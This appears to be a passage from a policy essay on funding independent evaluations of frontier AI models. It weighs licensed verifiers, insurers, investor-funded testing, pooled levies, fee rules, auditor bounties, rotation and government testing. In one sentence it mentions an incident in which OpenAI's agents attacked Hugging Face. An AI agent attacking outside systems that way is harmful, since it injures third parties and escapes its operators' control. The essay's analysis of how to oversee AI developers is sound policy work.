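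King argues that developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a lenient IVO can be fast, skilled and cheap. The pressure to be strict therefore has to come mainly from the threat of losing the licence.

The threat of losing its licence could strongly deter an IVO from softening reports. Suppose softening a report protects $500,000 of the IVO's profit, and its licence is worth $8 million. Softening loses money on average if the government would catch more than one such report in 16 and revoke the licence. If the government would catch only one in 50, the expected loss is $160,000, which is less than the profit protected.

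Officials can more credibly threaten to revoke the authorization of an independent verification organization (IVO) when there are several. If there were only two, revoking one's authorization might leave some developers unable to comply with the law, so officials would hesitate to do it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that the government could police IVOs well. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess IVOs' technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with that expertise and independence would have much less reason to rely on IVOs.

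Weil's argument is strong, but it takes fewer experts to check a sample of reports than to write all of them. In Gujarat, a system that included re-checking 20% of readings made auditors much more honest. A government could repeat one evaluation in five. This would work better for a test of hacking skill than for a judgment that a developer's precautions are adequate, where two good experts might honestly disagree.

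Even sampling would require well-paid government staff. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the American testing centre, and notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it. That is ten times the budget the Associated Press reported in 2026. Without a similar increase, Weil's doubts seem justified.

### Insurers as buyers

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance and have the insurers verify the developers' safety. An insurer that judged a developer too generously would have to pay the resulting claims. It could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, whose client would then lose money if the assessment was wrong. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil says neither task requires expertise in AI, but choosing a sensible minimum would be hard without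 some idea of how much damage a model could do.

Insurers have paid for safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a dangerous product are usually the ones it would hurt, so they look for safe products. But an AI model that carries out a cyberattack may mainly harm people who have never used it.

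Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers care about people outside the car because nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harming others. This is the closer precedent for AI, although an insurer can't buy an unreleased model to test the way anyone can buy a car and crash it.

There is also some evidence that premiums change behaviour. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial property who installed new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums. But the paper warns that many companies build products on the same few AI models, so a single fault could cause losses across several industries at once. An insurer can't spread that risk just by taking on more customers.

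Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme catastrophes. If the damage would bankrupt the insurer many times over, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An evaluation that reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05% would be worth $500 million to the public, but only $500,000 to an insurer whose coverage is capped at $1 billion.

For these risks, Weil proposes that insurers disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, with some government oversight. All developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, also help prevent catastrophes. This is convincing for incidents like OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, but less so for biological weapons, because a model that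 could help make them might cause no insurance claims until it caused an enormous one.

Developers could also shop for insurers. If three insurers estimate a developer's expected losses at $8 million, $10 million and $13 million a year, the first will probably offer the lowest premium and win the business. An insurer that underestimated common accidents would soon learn this from regular claims, but one that underestimated rare accidents could make a profit every year for decades.

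### Customers, investors and several governments

Large customers could ask for an outside evaluation before buying, and investors before investing. Tomei and colleagues include both in their case for governing AI through markets. But each customer or investor gets only part of an evaluation's benefit. If 100 customers would each gain $20,000 from a $400,000 evaluation, it is worth $2 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

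Credit rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings, but investors could share the ratings with others who hadn't paid. The agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time photocopying became cheap. With AI evaluations, a customer that commissioned a report would have a reason to keep it from competitors that had paid nothing. Customers could avoid this problem by paying for evaluations through a pooled fund.

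Investors have a further reason to keep evaluations secret. They want to know about a model's dangers before they invest, but once they own shares, they would lose money if those dangers became public. They may therefore pay for good evaluations that the public never sees.

Several governments would probably serve the public better as buyers, since they can publish results and are less likely to share one political interest. But in the short run, governments would compete with developers for the same few hundred specialists, and much of the new money might go into higher pay.

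The hardest problem for all these buyers is still getting the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. They can make consent a condition of something the developer wants. A bank that spends $2 million a year on a developer's models has little leverage if the developer earns $20 billion. An insurer has much more leverage if the developer can't lawfully operate without insurance, but a developer refused by one insurer could look for another with looser requirements.

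Unless the developer agrees to give access, a buyer needs a legal right to it. Holznagel notes that the DSA requires platforms to give their auditors all relevant data, and Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a limited right of access. Without such a right, even a well-funded public body depends on the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.1. For unreleased models, a right of access would therefore do more to create competition among buyers than another source of funding.

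### Getting into the market

New evaluators face similar obstacles. A developer may not want to give an unknown firm access to a secret model, and the firm can't build a reputation without that access. The firm also needs secure facilities. If these and the first contract negotiations cost $300,000, a firm earning $28,800 per evaluation, the profit in the earlier cost-based price, would need 11 evaluations to recover the money. It would also need staff, and would probably hire them from developers or other evaluators, so the number of firms could easily grow faster than the number of people who can do the work.

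*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends public testing tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help connecting evaluators with developers. Public tools and a shared secure facility would make it cheaper to start an evaluation firm. Training more specialists would take longer, but without it the existing specialists would mostly just be spread across more firms.

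Standard access terms would also help. A developer could offer every accredited evaluator the same model version, testing time and publication rights. New firms would spend less on lawyers, and the developer would find it harder to reward a lenient evaluator with better access. The terms would need a generous minimum, since a developer could otherwise give every evaluator the same inadequate access, such as four days of testing.

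Accreditation can itself keep new evaluators out. In 1975 the American financial regulator created an official category of rating agency, and many laws and investment rules came to rely on it. Bolton and colleagues report that seven agencies initially qualified, mergers reduced them to three, and the regulator admitted no new ones until 2003. An AI accreditor could make the same mistake by requiring ten years of experience or a large balance sheet, which would favor the accounting firms that dominate the DSA audits.

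A better requirement would be a practical exam in which the accreditor plants flaws in a test model, asks each applicant to find them, and publishes the results. A small new firm could pass. Everyone could also see if one evaluator missed 20% of the flaws and another missed 40%, so a developer that chose the weaker one would have to explain why.

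## Would a pooled fund or a regulated price work better?

Even in a competitive market, a developer usually chooses and pays its own evaluator. A pooled fund would instead collect money from several developers and have a separate body hire the evaluators. A regulated price would let developers keep choosing their evaluators but restrict what they pay them. The two can be combined, since a fund also needs some way to set evaluators' fees.

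In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reviewed the alternatives, including funds run by a regulator, industry levies, and payment by insurers or by large business users of AI. They thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention, but they recommended none of the options because there was so little evidence on how well each works. The most detailed later work is by Kalkar and colleagues, who designed a compulsory fund in November 2026. They drew on arrangements in other industries and did not test the design, so there is still little evidence on how well any of these options works.

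### A levy on AI investment

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that would select and pay evaluators. Developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggested 0.05%, which they estimated at about $10 million to $50 million. Charities could also contribute, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

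That range is what a single company would pay, not the size of the whole fund. The top companies' capital spending at the time ran from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, and 0.05% of that is $9.5 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie note that this is roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

Spending has grown greatly since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four companies' October 2026 forecasts of their full-year spending.

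| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

These figures overstate the levy because they cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. If half the spending counted as investment in general-purpose AI, the four companies would owe a total of $180 million to $185 million.

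A more serious flaw is that the levy would largely miss OpenAI and Anthropic. They rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so much of the investment behind their models appears in other companies' accounts, and Amazon could pay for tests of Claude. It would be fairer to charge each developer according to the computing it uses, whether owned or rented, but developers would then have to disclose how much they use.

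Capital spending can also fall quickly. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the big AI data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months. Such a cut would reduce the fund's income while existing models still needed testing, so the fund would need reserves.

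At first, though, the fund might have more money than it could sensibly spend. At the earlier cost-based price of $388,800, $365 million would buy about 940 six-week evaluations a year. With four people on each, that would take roughly 490 full-time researchers, which may be more than the field has. A levy of 0.01% on the same four companies would raise about $73 million and pay for nearly 190 evaluations.

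Developers have pooled money before, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) describes an AI Safety Fund to which four developers and several philanthropists committed just over $10 million. The fund was for research into testing methods, not for evaluations of any developer's next model. A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, distributed the money, but Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that AI companies had representatives on the advisory committee. That may be harmless for research grants, but it would be much less acceptable if the committee chose who tests those companies' models.

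### What the American audit levy pays for

The best-known compulsory levy of this kind finances the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Congress created the board after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The levy may not exceed the board's recoverable costs, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve it every year (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). The 2026 levy is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and securities brokers pay the rest (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026).

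The levy pays the board to register audit firms, set standards, inspect the firms' work and punish misconduct. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB is a precedent for making an industry finance its supervision, but not for a fund that hires the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues adopt the compulsory fee but extend its use to buying the evaluations.

A levy doesn't protect its recipient from political pressure either. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that, under pressure from the SEC, the PCAOB reduced its levy from the 2025 level of $375.9 million, cut its board members' pay and planned to shrink its staff of 864 by 47. An AI fund that annoyed the industry could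 easily face demands for similar cuts.

### A fund is a single buyer too

If every developer had to buy evaluations through one fund, the fund would be a monopsony by design. In the earlier example, a single buyer trying to keep its costs down bought 8 evaluations, compared with 12 for competing buyers. A fund would not have to do the same, because no shareholder keeps what it saves. It could aim for the number that is best for the public, which was 15 in that example and would cost $6 million at $400,000 each.

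A fund with a smaller budget would be tempted to underpay. With $4.08 million, it could buy 12 evaluations at $340,000 each, or 15 for $3.9 million if it bargained each evaluator down to the lowest price they would accept. The lower prices would look like good value for a year or two, but they would leave evaluators no money to train staff or build new tests.

The fund would also make evaluators more dependent on one payer. An evaluator that now gets a sixth of its income from each of six developers would get all of it from the fund. This is less worrying if the fund's managers have no interest in a lenient report, but an evaluator might still hesitate to criticise the fund's methods or embarrass the officials who approve its budget.

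A pooled fund could also favor insiders. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a track record in red-teaming and strong security, which are sensible requirements but hard for a new firm to meet. In a field this small, the people awarding contracts will often know the applicants. Kalkar and colleagues propose an allocation committee with fixed terms and rules on when members must step aside, plus a separate budget that includes grants for newcomers. They would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

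A voluntary fund is easier for the industry to capture, because a developer that dislikes a report can stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is partly protected from this because its money comes from an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million over six years. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust. They want a law that makes companies pay their AI evaluation fees in advance.

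A fund also leaves developers in control of access, so a developer could pay its full share and then allow only four days of testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes about access to an arbitration authority, which lawmakers would first have to create.

### When rivals buy together

Developers are competitors, so an agreement about how they buy evaluations could break antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the American rules. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The ban on price fixing can apply to buyers as well as sellers.

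In the earlier bargaining example, competition between two developers raised an evaluator's fee to $825,000. If the two had agreed that neither would pay more than $450,000, the evaluator would have earned $375,000 less. Their concern for safety would probably be a poor defence in an antitrust case. Developers would have a much stronger legal position if they only contributed money, an independent administrator set the fees, and each developer could still hire evaluators separately. Koivula and Tlaie also see independent management as a way to reduce antitrust concerns.

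Developers would face a further legal risk if they agreed on what happens after a bad result. Felstead discusses a plan for several developers to use one "mutual auditor" and promise to pause some of their work if any of their models fails. One company's failed model would then hold back its rivals' products, which a court might see as an illegal limit on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the developers' defence, but it would be simpler to leave such promises out of the fund's rules.

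American officials seem unlikely to offer a broad antitrust exemption. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" when AI companies ask for both an exemption and new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that companies can ask the department to review an arrangement in advance.

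Such a review would be worthwhile because existing guidance doesn't fit a joint buyer well. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but not those that share prices and costs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) says the law on joint research gives only partial protection, though the firm was writing about agreements to slow AI development.

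A compulsory levy should largely avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead notes that developers would not break antitrust law if they paused work because a law required it, and the same reasoning should protect developers that pay into a fund because Congress requires it.

### Five ways to set the fee

The six-week evaluation priced earlier costs $360,000 to do properly. Suppose the evaluator could do a superficial job for $200,000 without the buyer noticing. It could also pad its costs with $60,000 of unnecessary spending, perhaps on equipment. The table shows its profit in each case, in thousands of dollars.

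| Pay rule | Fee for careful work | Profit from careful work | Profit if it cuts effort | Profit if it pads costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 388.8 | 388.8 | 28.8 | 188.8 | −31.2 |
| Actual cost plus 8% | 388.8 | 28.8 | 16.0 | 33.6 |
| Negotiated fee, floor of 360 | 495.0 | 135.0 | 295.0 | 75.0 |
| Negotiated fee, ceiling of 388.8 | 388.8 | 28.8 | 188.8 | −31.2 |
| 28.8, plus 450 for passing a re-check | 388.8 on average | 28.8 | 8.8 | −31.2 |

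The negotiated fees are again based on the assumptions that the developer would pay up to $900,000 and that the evaluator can bargain for a quarter of the difference.

Under a fixed fee, the evaluator keeps the whole $160,000 it saves by cutting effort, and the buyer pays full price for a weak test. The evaluator has no reason to pad its costs, because it would be spending its own money.

Cost plus profit, the method behind the British defence formula, instead rewards higher spending. An evaluator that reports its spending honestly loses $12,800 by cutting effort and gains $4,800 by padding, while the buyer pays an extra $64,800. The gain from padding is small, though it is more tempting if the evaluator keeps the equipment. False timesheets are a bigger danger. An evaluator that does $200,000 of work and bills for $360,000 makes $188,800, the same as under a fixed fee, so somebody has to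 check its accounts.

As in the earlier examples, the ceiling transfers money from the evaluator to the developer. A $360,000 floor has no effect because the negotiated fee is higher, but a higher floor could help careful evaluators win work. If the developer knows about the superficial evaluator's lower costs and doesn't mind the weaker test, it can hire that evaluator for $375,000 and save $120,000. A floor of $450,000 would reduce the saving to $45,000, but it would also pay the superficial evaluator an extra $75,000 for bad work.

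The accuracy bonus is the only rule in the table that makes careful work the most profitable choice. This result assumes that a second team re-checks every evaluation, and that careful evaluators pass the re-check 80% of the time and superficial ones 40%. Careful work therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $400,000 to outweigh the $160,000 an evaluator saves by cutting effort. If the second team re-checked only one evaluation in five, as in the Gujarat experiment, the bonus would have to exceed $2 million.

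Bonuses that large would be hard on honest evaluators. One in five careful evaluations would fail the re-check, and the evaluator would lose $331,200 each time. Few small non-profits could survive two such losses. A smaller bonus could still help if evaluators with poor records also lost future work, because each evaluator would then have more at stake than one fee.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers evidence that others can inspect. The evaluator would have to follow a plan approved in advance and justify any changes. These conditions would make it harder to collect a fixed fee for half the work, although they can't guarantee inventive testing. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures.

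### Rewards for catching unsafe companies

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) provides an argument for that last rule, which may seem odd because an evaluator's job is to find failures. The paper uses game theory to study how a government should reward private auditors when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

The main model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in quality, which costs more than it earns. In the main example, a high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a low-quality one has no chance. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to take precautions, and skipping precautions gets their products to market sooner. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy whoever is doing best.

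If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, good auditors earn no bounties, because the companies they audit behave safely. The auditors then stop investing in quality, and the companies go back to taking risks. In the model, bounties had almost no lasting effect on anyone's behaviour, and larger bounties did not help.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor, then taking the payment back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. If careless auditors never catch anything, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. That extra cost was $160,000 in the fee example above, and the model's main example sets the payment at 1.2 times the extra cost, which here would be $192,000. A careful auditor whose clients behave safely keeps the payment and comes out $32,000 ahead, while a careless auditor loses it because its clients take risks, and so gains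 nothing.

Many auditors in the model then invest in quality when the risks are high enough to justify it. Some still become complacent after a period when every company has behaved safely.

The recommendation is harder to apply to AI than the warning about bounties. The government has to find out when an auditor missed something, which could take years. The benefits also weakened when Bova et al. reduced the assumed number of AI companies to about 10, close to the real number at the frontier. Small evaluators might refuse the work if one honest mistake could cost them $192,000. A fund could limit that risk by taking money back only when an evaluator had departed from its approved plan.

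The case against bounties does not apply to those that developers offer outsiders for finding flaws in their models. Bova et al. note that developers offer these rewards themselves and generally face no punishment for what people find. If a regulator began to penalise developers based on those findings, the same problem could arise.

### Lotteries and rotation

A fund also has to decide which evaluator tests which developer. If it drew at random from five qualified evaluators, each would have a one-in-five chance of the next job, however harsh its last report had been. Developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator, though they could still reward one with better access or job offers.

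Lotteries work less well when few evaluators are qualified. If only two can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, a lottery might assign the riskiest model to the weaker one. Kalkar and colleagues would first select evaluators by expertise, security and the quality of their past work, then use rotation or competitive bidding among those that qualify. A developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

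Koivula and Tlaie would require developers to change evaluators after a set period, as British listed companies must change auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that rotation reduces continuity, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. In the earlier example, learning the systems cost $500,000 and each of six evaluations cost another $400,000. One evaluator could do all six for $2.9 million. Changing evaluators halfway would raise the total to $3.4 million, and changing every time would raise it to $5.4 million.

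Paying 17% more for one change of evaluator seems reasonable for a developer whose models could do serious harm. An evaluator that must leave after its third report has no renewal to protect when it writes that report. Changing evaluators every time would cost 86% more, and no evaluator would know the systems well.

### Testing by government staff

A government could also do the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, in fields including aviation, medical software, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where the possible harm was great, the risks were poorly understood, the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check, or a few companies dominated the market. For example, government inspectors are heavily involved in certifying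 aircraft, while private auditors examine most radio devices under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Government staff or government-appointed experts would take part directly in tests that concern critical risks or require a look inside the model. Private firms could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that only require sending the model questions. This seems sensible, although the study describes how the nine regimes divide the work and does not measure which are most effective.

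They estimate that the public body would need hundreds of staff in a market as large as America's. They scaled other regimes to the size of the AI industry and got 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. These rough estimates are for an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so they are probably too low now. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, or about $86 million at the exchange rate used earlier. That is less than a quarter of what the 0.05% levy would raise from the four companies.

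Bova et al. also compared their private auditors with a government regulator that always tests to a high standard. With the same chance of catching unsafe companies, the regulator prevented more unsafe behaviour. But it also slowed down many more companies whose risks were low enough that society would have preferred them to move faster. That delay would be a minor drawback for tests of biological or nuclear risk, but it is a reason not to have officials run every routine benchmark.

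Government testing replaces the evaluator's fee with a salary, and the government can underpay its staff too. Few public agencies could match METR's salaries. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testing from a mixture of taxes and industry fees. American drug regulation is a closer precedent for this than the PCAOB. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency decides whether each drug is safe.
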